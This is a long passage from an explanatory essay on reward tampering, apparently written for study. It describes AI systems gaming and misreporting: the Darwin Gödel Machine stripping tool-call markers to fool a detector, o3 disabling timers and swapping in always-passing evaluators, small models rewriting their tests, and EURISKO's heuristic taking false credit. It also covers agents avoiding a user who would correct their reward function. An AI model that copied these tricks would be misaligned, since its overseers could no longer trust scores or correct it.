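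Warnings can also disappear during a single job. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that stop following earlier safety requirements because those requirements are no longer in the text the model is currently using.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that store a successful strategy without the conditions under which it was acceptable. If the owner once let the robot move the piano, for example, the robot might record only that moving the piano helps it reach the dust. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a legitimate entry can become unsafe when an agent applies it more widely, or gives it more authority, than the original situation justified.

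A false lesson in memory can keep an agent from discovering its mistake. For example, an agent that wrongly concludes that "approach A always fails" may never try A again, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the note. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), the survey that gives this example, suggests checking such conclusions against outside evidence and letting them expire if nothing confirms them.

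All of these failures can happen without intent to tamper. The agent may have every reason to keep accurate and useful notes, as the cleaning robot does, and still end up with a memory that makes it act badly.

One remedy is to test an entry before saving it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) counts an update as harmful if it later leads to unsafe or incorrect behaviour on held-out tests. Its method saved fewer unsafe updates than the alternatives and had the best memory performance, but each check takes extra computation. Such tests will probably work less well for a warning that matters once a year, because someone has to think of the rare situation before they can test for it.

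### Objects that do the work of memory

An agent can also record information in its surroundings. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) follows a language-model agent called Eko in a simulated world of blocks. Eko placed a block where its notes called for a marker, but the block made the path too narrow. Eko first planned a detour around the block. An hour later it moved the block elsewhere, walked the route without it, and rewrote its notes to record that the approach was deliberately unmarked.

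Eko first changed the world to match its notes, and later edited the notes themselves to match the world. Either change can make the notes accurate, so someone who later finds accurate notes can't tell from them alone whether Eko changed the notes or the world.

Martin and colleagues prove that their artifacts, observations such as a folded page corner that guarantee an earlier one, can do some of the work of memory. Let H be a history of m observations, with m greater than 1, that contains at least one artifact. Then there is a shorter history H′, with m − 1 observations, such that

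$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H')$$

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and O with the subscript t+1 is the next observation. The shorter history is therefore just as useful for predicting the next observation.

Martin and colleagues define when an agent relies on such objects by comparing its world with a copy. The copy has the same observations, actions and rewards, but enough added randomness that no mark guarantees anything about the past. The agent "externalises" memory if no agent of the same design, with the same or less internal capacity, performs as well in the copy.

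The copy is also a fair model of tampering. If a child sometimes folds page corners for fun, a folded corner no longer guarantees that the reader stopped there. Even if it is right 99 times out of 100, it no longer meets the definition of an artifact, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem covers only perfectly reliable marks, which an embedded agent can seldom count on when others can reach the same objects.

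### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would change its code only after proving the change beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The agent edits the Python code around its language model, but not the model itself. This code determines what tools the model has and how it works through a task.

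In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent reads the logs of its own evaluation, proposes an improvement, and writes it into its code to produce a child. The system then tests the child on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on the benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20%.

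When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote a command and its result into the log as plain text without running anything. In one example, it listed six software tests as passed, though none had run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by the company that helped develop the system, adds that this false log became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code as tested.

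Zhang and colleagues then ran the system for 150 rounds with a score that rewarded agents for fixing this fault. The agent's program put special markers in the log whenever it actually used a tool. A detector searched for those markers in the model's plain text, where they could appear only if the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn up to one point for a log without invented calls. If the log had none, the agent could earn up to one more point for using tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

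The agent with the second-highest score, node 96, got 1.67. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool use so that invented calls were easier to detect. They then tried several ways to remove these calls, such as deleting a call from the text if no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues found no cheating in this line.

Node 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. The change that produced it removed the markers from the log, despite instructions to leave them alone. The detector then had nothing to find, although the model still invented tool calls.

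Both lines edited the log. Deleting an invented call made it a more reliable record of what had happened, but removing the markers made it less reliable. Node 114 did not change the detector's code, so in the terms introduced earlier, it changed the measurement and not the measurer. It did this by rewriting part of its own program, which shows that an agent can edit its own code without editing the rule that scores it.

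The edit could also affect later agents. A parent plans its next modification from its evaluation logs, and node 114's logs no longer contained the markers that exposed the fault, so its descendants would have had less reason to fix it. The perfect score also made the system more likely to choose node 114 as a parent.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents because they had found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. This was not enough, because the agents could still change the code that wrote the markers. The researchers caught the change by reading the archive, which recorded every modification and was maintained by a process the agents could not alter.

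### A heuristic that took the credit

The case doesn't show what, if anything, the model was trying to achieve. A system that generates many variants and favours those that score highest can arrive at such an edit without planning it. Something similar happened more than forty years earlier in the computer scientist Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, which had no language model.

EURISKO searched for new concepts and new heuristics, which are rules of thumb for guiding a search. It designed the fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. The program kept a record for each concept and heuristic. Each record had a "Worth" slot, which held a number from 0 to 1,000, and a "MyCreator" slot, which held the name of whoever or whatever had made it. The journalist George Johnson writes that the creator slots all contained Lenat's name at first, and that the names of heuristics filled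 more and more of them as the program ran.

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes H59, one of the first heuristics the program produced, which quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what was so good about it. When he monitored the program more closely, he found that whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Other things being equal, EURISKO favored running heuristics with a higher Worth. Lenat also kept records of who had created what so that heuristics could look for patterns in them, such as in everything one new heuristic had produced. A false credit could therefore raise H59's standing and mislead the program's later learning. As with node 114, the rule for awarding credit had not changed, but the entries it relied on were false.

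Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. This protected code resembles Hibbard's small secure memory and the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each is kept out of the agent's reach and used to check or limit the rest of the system.

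### Who reads this record?

The same file can be both an agent's memory and its log, depending on who or what reads it. Editing the file has effects beyond the file only if someone or something reads it, and those effects depend on how each reader uses it. If the agent reads the file before acting, an edit can change its next action. If an evaluator reads it, an edit can change the score. If the file guides the next round of training or programming, an edit can change the agent's successor.

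Suppose the cleaning robot keeps one list of jobs, which three readers use. The list contains the line "kitchen: done", but the kitchen is dirty.

| Reader | Use of the list | Possible effect of the false line |
|---|---|---|
| The robot, each morning | Decides which room to clean | It skips the kitchen, which stays dirty |
| The owner, each Sunday | Rates the robot's work | The robot gets a better rating |
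| An engineer, each month | Chooses which routines to keep in the next version | A routine that misses the kitchen survives |

The robot has no reason to falsify its own memory, but it may have a reason to falsify a log that affects its reward. When one file serves as both, a false line can earn the robot a better rating but also misinform it later. If the better rating adds b to its reward and the misinformation reduces its later reward by c, a robot that maximises reward gains from the false line only when b is greater than c.

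The robot loses c by falsifying the log because it relies on the same file as its owner. The false test results in the Darwin Gödel Machine did similar harm, since they misled the agent that wrote them. If the owner gives the robot a separate notebook, this loss disappears, because the robot can falsify the log without confusing itself. Separating the files therefore protects the owner only if the robot can also no longer rewrite the log, for example because another device records which rooms it enters.

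The test's result can change even if the file doesn't. An old list that only the robot used becomes part of the scoring when the owner starts to read it, and part of the robot's design when an engineer trains a new version on it. The test also doesn't show whether an edit is improper, since correcting the line to "kitchen: not done" would affect the same three readers.

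## The reward function as an object the agent can change

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, node 114 got its perfect score by removing markers from a log, without changing the detector's code. An agent that can reach the scoring code could act more directly by rewriting the program that computes its reward. Everitt and colleagues use the term "reward-function tampering" for improper influence on the implemented reward function or on the process that updates it. Their model shows when an agent has a reason to tamper in this way and how a designer could remove that reason.

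### Two scores for every state

In the model, the world is in some state S_t at each time step t, and the agent takes an action A_t. The reward program has a fixed form, R, and adjustable settings, Θ_t, which determine what it rewards at that moment. These settings represent the implemented reward function. A second set of settings, Θ_*, represents the intended reward function and never changes. Every state therefore has two scores:

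$$R_t = R(S_t;\, \Theta_t), \qquad R_t^* = R(S_t;\, \Theta_*)$$

The first is the observed reward, which the agent receives. The second is the intended reward, which no program computes.

The next settings, Θ_{t+1}, can depend on the current settings, the intended ones, the state and the agent's action. An owner's correction and an agent's edit both appear in the model as a change from Θ_t to Θ_{t+1}, so the change alone doesn't show whether the agent tampered. Everitt and colleagues therefore add a list of conditions under which the user expects the implemented function to end up matching the intended one. Typical conditions are that the agent leaves the reward program's code alone and doesn't interfere with the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers when it makes one of these conditions fail. (A standard decision model has no such list, so nobody can identify tampering from that model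 alone.)

In the causal influence diagram, an action can now raise the reward through either the state or the settings. Users care about the state of the world and rarely about the settings, so they want the agent to raise the reward through the state. The paper's Claim 1 is that a standard reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises observed reward, may have an instrumental goal to raise it through the settings. There are exceptions. For example, the agent gains nothing by changing a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward.

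### Rocks and diamonds

The running example is a small grid with one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The agent pushes an object by walking into it. At each step it receives

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot D + \theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot K$$

where D and K are the numbers of diamonds and rocks in the goal area, and each θ is either +1 or −1. The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. By mistake, the program starts with these the wrong way round.

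A user stands on one square, and when the agent crosses that square, both settings change to their intended values. Each setting also has its own square, and the agent flips the setting by stepping there. The conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user or step on the setting squares.

A standard agent steps once on the diamond setting's square, which makes both settings +1, and then pushes everything into the goal area. From then on it observes a reward of 1 + 2 = 3 at every step. The intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than if the agent had stood still. An honest agent does best by crossing the user's square and pushing in only the diamond, which gives an observed and intended reward of 1.

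### Using the reward function to judge plans

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is in France" uses the word "Paris", while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions it. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, applies this distinction to reward.

A reward function takes in a state of the world and returns a number. A standard agent learns to predict this number and chooses the plan with the highest predicted value. Its goal is only to make the function's output as high as possible, so if changing the function would raise the output, changing it is a good plan by that standard.

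Alternatively, the agent can use its current reward function to score the future it predicts from each plan. If a plan includes changing the reward function, the agent still scores the resulting future with the current one, so the change itself adds nothing to the plan's score.

Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward optimisation. In their notation, an agent choosing at step k, with m as the last step, changes what it maximises as follows:

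$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k)$$

The only difference is the subscript on Θ. Θ_t is the reward function in place at each future step, which the agent may be able to change. Θ_k is the reward function in place before the agent acts, so the agent's actions can't affect it.

The grid starts with reward settings of +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Under these settings, the standard agent's plan of pushing in all three objects is worth 2 − 1 = 1 per step, while pushing in only the rocks is worth 2. A current-reward agent therefore has no reason to use the diamond square.

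Everitt and colleagues think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, while designing the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function. He had the machine evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function. Daniel Dewey's "observation-utility" agent, proposed in 2011, follows the same principle, but its function evaluates histories of observations and actions instead of states. Neither design by itself deals with reward-input tampering, in which the agent gives false information to a reward function it has left unchanged.

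Demski prefers this redesign to patching a standard agent. Even if a designer punished every attempt to manipulate the reward, or made the agent falsely believe that manipulation is impossible, the agent would still aim for a higher output from the box, and the designer would have to keep working against that incentive.

The solution requires a function that designers can specify. Demski calls that case the "easy problem" of wireheading. Getting an agent to satisfy a person without manipulating them is much harder, because the agent has to learn the function from feedback it can influence.

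Even a fixed function can cause problems if the agent can't calculate it. Demski imagines an AI whose goal is to do whatever an idealised human society would decide after deliberating under the best conditions. The AI can't simulate this society, so it has to estimate the decision. Suppose the society, to understand the real world, would run a simulation containing a copy of the AI. If the copy could break out and take over the deliberations, the AI could make its own goal easier to satisfy by being the kind of AI that breaks out. It would then have influence over its goal even though the society is hypothetical. Demski tentatively suggests that the AI should ignore any effect its choices have on its estimate of its goal, and count only their effects on the real world.

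### Planning for a change of goal

A current-reward agent judges each plan by the reward function it has at the time, so its plans can change when the function does. On the grid, it might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction to that function, push them out again to make room for the diamond. This behaviour is time-inconsistent, and an agent can either plan for this inconsistency or ignore it.

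An agent that plans for changes to its reward function predicts that its later self will act on the later function. The paper calls such agents "TI-considering", where TI stands for time-inconsistency. If such an agent wants rocks now, it has a reason to make sure that it will still want rocks tomorrow. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would protect their reward functions for this reason. On the diagram, the path is action → later settings → later action → state → reward, and the agent calculates that reward with its current function.

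On the grid, this agent avoids the setting squares, as the designer hoped, but it also walks around the user. It then pushes in both rocks, observing a reward of 2 but earning an intended reward of −2, worse than the standard agent's −1. Unlike the standard agent, it never edits its reward function. It has still tampered, because it breaks one of the conditions by avoiding the user, who wanted to change that function.

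The other design, which the paper calls "TI-ignoring", plans as if the agent will always use its current reward function. The idea comes from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that don't resist interruption. The agent plans as if later settings can't affect its actions and, through them, its reward, so it has no reason to protect the function or change it. On the grid, the user's square lies directly between the agent's starting point and the objects. The agent crosses it, which corrects the settings, and then pushes in the diamond as intended.

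| Agent | Final settings (diamond, rock) | Objects in the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1, +1 | Diamond and both rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Current-reward, plans for a change of goal | −1, +1 | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current-reward, ignores a change of goal | +1, −1 | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

The good result in the last row depends partly on the map. If the user stood in a far corner, this agent would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that treat the user as a source of information about the intended function. Such an agent would go to the user on purpose if it knew the user's corrections were trustworthy.

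The choice between the two designs depends on whether the designer worries more about accidental changes to the reward function or about an agent that resists deliberate ones. An agent that plans for changes to its goal will protect its reward function from its owner as well as from a failing disk, while an agent that ignores such changes won't protect it from either.

Designers may also get one of these attitudes without choosing it. SARSA and Q-learning are two standard methods for learning how much reward to expect from an action. SARSA bases its estimate on the next action the agent actually takes, while Q-learning uses the best one available. If a changed reward function will later make the agent act badly by today's standards, SARSA's estimate can reflect that, but Q-learning's is calculated as if the agent will still act well. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some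 variants of SARSA may naturally lead an agent to plan for a change of goal, while Q-learning may naturally lead it to ignore one.

### Three assumptions behind the guarantees

Claim 2 concerns current-reward agents that plan for a change of goal. Under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal they may have for the reward function is to preserve it. They can still accept changes to the code, as long as any plan that is best under the new function is also best under the old one. Claim 3, which needs only the first and third assumptions, is that agents that ignore a change of goal have no instrumental goal to influence the function.

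The first assumption is that the reward function is private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function and react to it, this assumption fails, and both designs can fail with it. An agent might change its function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. Suppose the cleaning robot wants to borrow a neighbour's vacuum cleaner, and the neighbour first reads the robot's code to see whether it values returning things. The robot might then adopt that value because its current function gives a clean floor a high score, and borrowing the vacuum cleaner would let it clean the floor.

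The second assumption is that the reward functions carry no information about how the world will respond to the agent's actions. If they do, an agent might alter its function because the user's reaction could reveal something useful. This isn't a problem for an agent that ignores the change of goal and assumes that its later selves will never look at their later reward functions, because it then expects to learn nothing from them.

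The third assumption is that the current function scores future states of the world regardless of which reward function is in place at the time. A well-meaning owner could break this assumption by adding a rule such as "one extra point for every day the robot runs the newest version of its reward program". The robot would then have a reason to install new versions, or to relabel the old one as new. Using the current function to judge plans would not prevent this, because the current function itself rewards the edit.

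Everitt and colleagues accept that in many settings the assumptions won't fully hold, and recommend judging case by case how far they do. The privacy assumption looks especially doubtful for an embedded agent, whose reward function is a file that an owner, an engineer or another program may read. The claims are also only about incentives, so an agent could still overwrite its reward function by accident, or faithfully follow a bad one, as the agent that collected rocks did.

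### Language models that edit their own tests

The agents discussed so far all have an explicit reward function that they can consult while planning, but a language model usually doesn't. During training, a separate program scores the model's output, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights. Even so, models that write code can sometimes access the tests used to grade them.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues, was an early study of reward tampering in language models. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, describe it as part of a line of controlled stress tests, in which researchers make tampering possible to see whether it occurs. Such tests can show that models are capable of tampering, but not how often they would do it in settings that developers had tried to secure.

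METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) supplied evidence of that second kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had designed its tasks to resist cheating, but OpenAI's model o3 still cheated. In one case, the model had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code searched the running scorer's memory for the correct answer and returned it. The code also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the program appeared almost infinitely fast. In another, o3 submitted an object that counted as equal to anything the scorer compared it with. In a third, it replaced the evaluation function with one that always reported success.

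These three tricks change different things. Disabling the timer step changes the measurement, so the unchanged scoring rule receives a false time. Replacing the evaluation function changes the scoring rule itself. The object that equals everything is harder to classify, because the scorer's file stays the same but its comparison now succeeds whatever the correct answer is.

An earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, one of METR's sets of tasks, but in every run on one task in RE-Bench, another set. Across all tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. One possible reason is that the model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which makes it easier to bypass and may also make the model more likely to think of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and they used different supporting software.

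Telling o3 not to cheat had little effect. METR added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times (results reproduced in Rogero 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat", 70% with "Please do not reward hack" and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. The difference between 80% and 95% is three runs, so the last instruction may not have increased cheating. But o3 seems to have been able to recognize that its plan went against the user's intention. After it produced the plan to disable the timer step, the evaluators asked ten times whether this matched what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time.

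Rogero also quotes OpenAI models that considered similar tricks during training, such as "We can circumvent verify to always return true." In most of the 2026 cases in the same overview, the models found the answers or the hidden tests and did not change the grader. For example, the software company Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark, and the reviewer judged that Opus had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts.

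#### A model trained with access to its tests

Wu and Tang studied how tampering developed in a setting that made it easy. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. An answer earned 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models also had write access to the function that ran the tests, though nobody told them to use it.

Training went through three phases. From the first steps, the models tried to rewrite the tests in many of their answers, but the new tests still contained real checks, which the models' own solutions failed. After about ten steps, the models mostly turned to solving the problems honestly, but had little success on medium and hard ones. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail. The pattern appeared in both models with five different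 random seeds.

The models seem to have tampered a second time because they earned too little reward by solving problems honestly. When the problems were easier, Phi kept solving them and never went back to rewriting tests, but Llama solved fewer and did go back. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could count in each training step, both models returned to tampering sooner.

By the end of training, Phi rewrote the tests in 99.9% of its answers and Llama in 78.9%. Without access to the tests, Phi solved only 1.2% of the problems and Llama 1.9%. Copies trained without access solved 15.2% and 6.8%, and when the researchers later gave them access, they rewrote the tests in only 2.5% and 1.9% of answers. The high rates of tampering therefore came from training that rewarded it, rather than from access alone. Wu and Tang don't present their setting as typical, and they note that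 denying an agent write access to its tests is generally simpler than the countermeasures they developed.

#### Agents that rewrite the code around them

Self-improving systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can't avoid the problem so easily, because the agents are supposed to edit their own code. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines published runs of four such systems and one automated research system. The "harness" is the code around the language model, including the parts that run, score and record each new version. In the paper's opening example, two lines of a large and mostly harmless change overwrite the recorded accuracy with a perfect 1.0.

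A language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, audited each round of changes. It flagged tampering in 63.1% of rounds for the Darwin Gödel Machine and in 18.3% to 84.6% of rounds for the other systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best final agents carried an average of 3.5 flagged edits, and flagged edits from the first ten rounds could still be active in the final agent after 80 rounds.

These percentages are probably too high as estimates of tampering with a reward function. Wang and colleagues count many other faults, such as missing records and results attributed to the wrong version, and they don't consider whether an edit helped the agent. The auditor also makes mistakes. In a test with planted edits, it found 74.9% of the bad ones but also flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if false alarms were independent, it would flag about 48% of clean rounds containing ten edits each. The planted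 harmless edits were deliberately similar to tampering, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary edits may well be lower.

#### Which settings invited tampering

The studies can't be compared directly, because some researchers opened the grader to the model on purpose and others tried to keep it closed. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), for example, describes coding tasks in which one of five tests contradicts the instructions, so no honest solution can pass them all. The agent can edit the test file but is told not to, and the researchers count any edit as cheating. They also restore the original tests and rerun the agent's solution. If it passes the faulty test, they count that as cheating too, because it indicates that the agent wrote the solution specially to satisfy that test. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), the researchers instead hardened every layer of the test environment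 they controlled.

| Study | Access to the grader | Did researchers set it up to permit tampering? |
|---|---|---|
| Denison and colleagues | Deliberately open to tampering | Yes |
| Wu and Tang | Write access to the test function | Yes |
| *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* | Test file editable, but instructions forbid editing it | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Agents edit their own code, which can include scoring and records | They audited systems built for self-modification, not to invite tampering |
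| METR | Scoring code visible in some tasks, with loopholes the designers had missed | No |
| *Coding or Cheating?* | Restricted by the sandbox and the surrounding program | No |

### Does reward become the model's goal?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues against inferring that a model wants reward from the fact that it rewrites its tests. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. An agent that learned to eat pizza because it was rewarded for doing so would qualify only if it preferred the reward to the pizza. Turner doubts that training usually produces such agents, because reward changes a model's weights and need not be something the model thinks about or wants.

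The training method that Wu and Tang used, GRPO, illustrates the point. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers, and the algorithm gives each answer i an "advantage",

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where r_i is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all 16 rewards. It then adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that 15 answers compile but fail the tests, for a reward of 0.5 each, and one rewrites the tests and gets 3.5. The rewriting answer has an advantage of about 3.9, and the others have −0.26. Rewriting becomes more likely, whether the model was after the reward or hit on the trick by chance. Nothing in the calculation requires the model to have any idea of reward.

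A note added in 2023 restricts Turner's argument to methods like this one, which adjust a policy directly without having the agent plan with a model of the environment. AIXI and the standard agent on the grid choose actions by comparing predicted rewards, so reward is their goal by construction and the argument doesn't affect Claim 1. The writer gwern thinks that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to the discussion post *when is reward ever the optimization target*. This disagreement is partly about words, since a training algorithm can optimize for reward while the policy it produces pursues a different goal.

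Demski agrees that reinforcement-learning agents don't necessarily try to control their reward, but he worries that training can't correct the ones that do. Suppose two models are equally competent, but one aims to solve the problem and the other aims for whatever the reward process will score highly. The second will earn at least as much reward as the first, so feedback from that process can't favor the first. In the GRPO example, an honest solution would also have earned 3.5, so training would have reinforced it only as much as rewriting the tests.

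Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same argument in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, where they compare reward-seeking with an ordinary training error. In an earlier experiment, an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, because that was where the coin had been. A trainer can fix this by moving the coin, so that running right no longer earns reward. No such fix exists for a model that aims at what the grader rewards, because satisfying the grader earns reward in every training example.

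Developers can add a second detector that penalises tampering. Wu and Tang's best countermeasure reduced the reward for answers whose internal activity resembled shortcut-taking, and it cut Phi's rate of rewriting from 99.9% to 24.9%. But the detector then becomes part of the training process, and a model that aims at the outcome of that whole process would take the detector into account, so this result doesn't refute Demski.

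One critic who shares Turner's view replied to Demski that if a model comes to care about diamonds before it knows anything about its training, it may already behave so well that later rewards hardly change it. Demski disagreed, with low confidence. To him, the theory of how large networks learn suggests that the order of the evidence makes little difference, though it perhaps matters more in reinforcement learning than in language models. The critic answered that this couldn't be true in general, since an AI that cared about diamonds could learn about the training process and then set its own learning rate to zero.

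Even if training can't penalise reward-seeking, it may not produce any. Evidence from small models gives Turner some support. Wu and Tang measured how strongly three concepts showed up in their models' internal activity as tampering spread. "Shortcut" tracked tampering closely, while "evaluation awareness" rose moderately in Phi and hardly at all in Llama. They conclude that the models treated rewriting the tests mainly as a shortcut, and less as a way of handling an evaluator.

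Evidence from a larger model suggests the opposite. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then got a task it could finish only by using a certain file-editing tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

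For the early version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise in 40% of runs, compared with 24% for the other copy. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. In tests of coding style, the late version also followed the grader's supposed preferences more than the early one did, while behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main coding tests.

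This resembles the choice in Turner's definition between doing the task as intended and doing what earns reward, except that the test itself gave no reward, just as o3 received none for its scores in METR's evaluations. Even before it read any of the documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

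## Sensors, inputs and beliefs

Current-reward optimisation doesn't prevent reward-input tampering, because an unchanged reward function can still receive false information. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. Its current reward function reads the same GPS signal, so it scores a fake arrival as highly as a real one.

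### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), asked what different agents would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. Their "delusion box" is any mechanism that makes this possible. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the outside world and a program to the box:

$$o_t = d_t(\hat{o}_t)$$

Here ô is the observation that the outside world produces, d is the agent's program, and o is what the agent receives. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The four agents are variants of AIXI that differ in what they value and how they weigh the future.

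| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Replaces the reward with 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet its goal, as soon as possible | Plays itself the shortest sequence that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct guesses about its next observation | Plays itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Doesn't use it consistently |

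The reward-seeking agent weighs the box against honest work. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p per step, since a working box pays 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), even if a world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent therefore starts to use the box, at the latest, when

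$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

If honest work earns a reward of 0.5, the threshold is 2/3, and if it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. A higher reward for honest work delays the delusion but doesn't prevent it, because exploration can make the agent almost certain that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent halves the value of success for every step needed to reach it. Suppose that honest work needs ten steps, but three fake observations would satisfy the goal. Honest success is then worth 2⁻¹⁰ and fake success 2⁻³, so the agent tries the box even if it thinks the probability that the box exists is only slightly above 1 in 128.

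The prediction-seeking agent makes mistakes while it learns how a complicated world works, and it makes fewer if it sets the delusion box to show only zeros. Those zeros can't rule out any world that contains a delusion box, so the knowledge-seeking agent has to look outside the box to learn which of those worlds it is in. As in their work on memory, Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by arguments, not as full proofs.

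The reward-seeking agent can change its reward and leave the rest of its input alone, so it still sees the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world or anything in it that threatens them. Ring and Orseau argue that when the environment can also rewrite an agent's code, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box may behave like an agent whose only goal is survival.

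They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general AI. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that such an agent's goal is very specialised, and that designers need a method that works for many goals. For example, a knowledge-seeking robot would examine the kitchen floor carefully but have no particular reason to sweep it.

Majha and colleagues tested a form of the delusion box on software that approximates AIXI. In a small grid, they added a tile that made every later observation look as if the agent were surrounded by gold. The agent went to the tile, as the theory predicts. Agents in these experiments sometimes missed such opportunities, but consistently took them when they could plan far enough ahead. As the influence diagrams imply, an agent whose reward doesn't depend on its observations gains nothing by faking them.

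### Fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues describe the tampering with a modifiable observation parameter, Θᴼ:

$$O_t = O(S_t;\, \Theta^O_t)$$

The observation O depends on the state S and on this parameter, which represents how the relevant parts of the state appear in the observation. Some variation in the parameter is normal, since a robot that turns its head sees something different. The agent tampers if it moves the parameter outside the range the designer intended. According to their Claim 6, a standard reinforcement-learning agent may have an instrumental goal to do this, because its action can affect the reward by changing the parameter and, through it, the observation.

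The example is another rocks-and-diamonds grid. This time the agent sees only the four squares above and to the right of it, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. One special square adds a fake diamond to the view, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, like pictures taped to a lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all of them disappear.

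An honest agent can finish in two moves by stepping up and then right, which pushes the real diamond into the goal area. But an agent can get more reward by returning to the fake-diamond square until it has filled all four visible squares, and then going to the goal area. The reward function still counts correctly, but it is now counting pictures of diamonds instead of real ones.

The fakes also hinder the agent, because they hide whatever is really in those squares. The agent and the reward function use the same observations here. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could tamper with that camera and still see where it was going. Everitt and colleagues therefore expect a stronger incentive to tamper when the two have separate observations.

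### A picture in front of the camera

Suppose the cleaning robot holds a photograph of a spotless floor in front of its camera. The robot has moved an object but has not changed how the camera works. The camera still accurately records whatever is in front of it, which is now the photograph.

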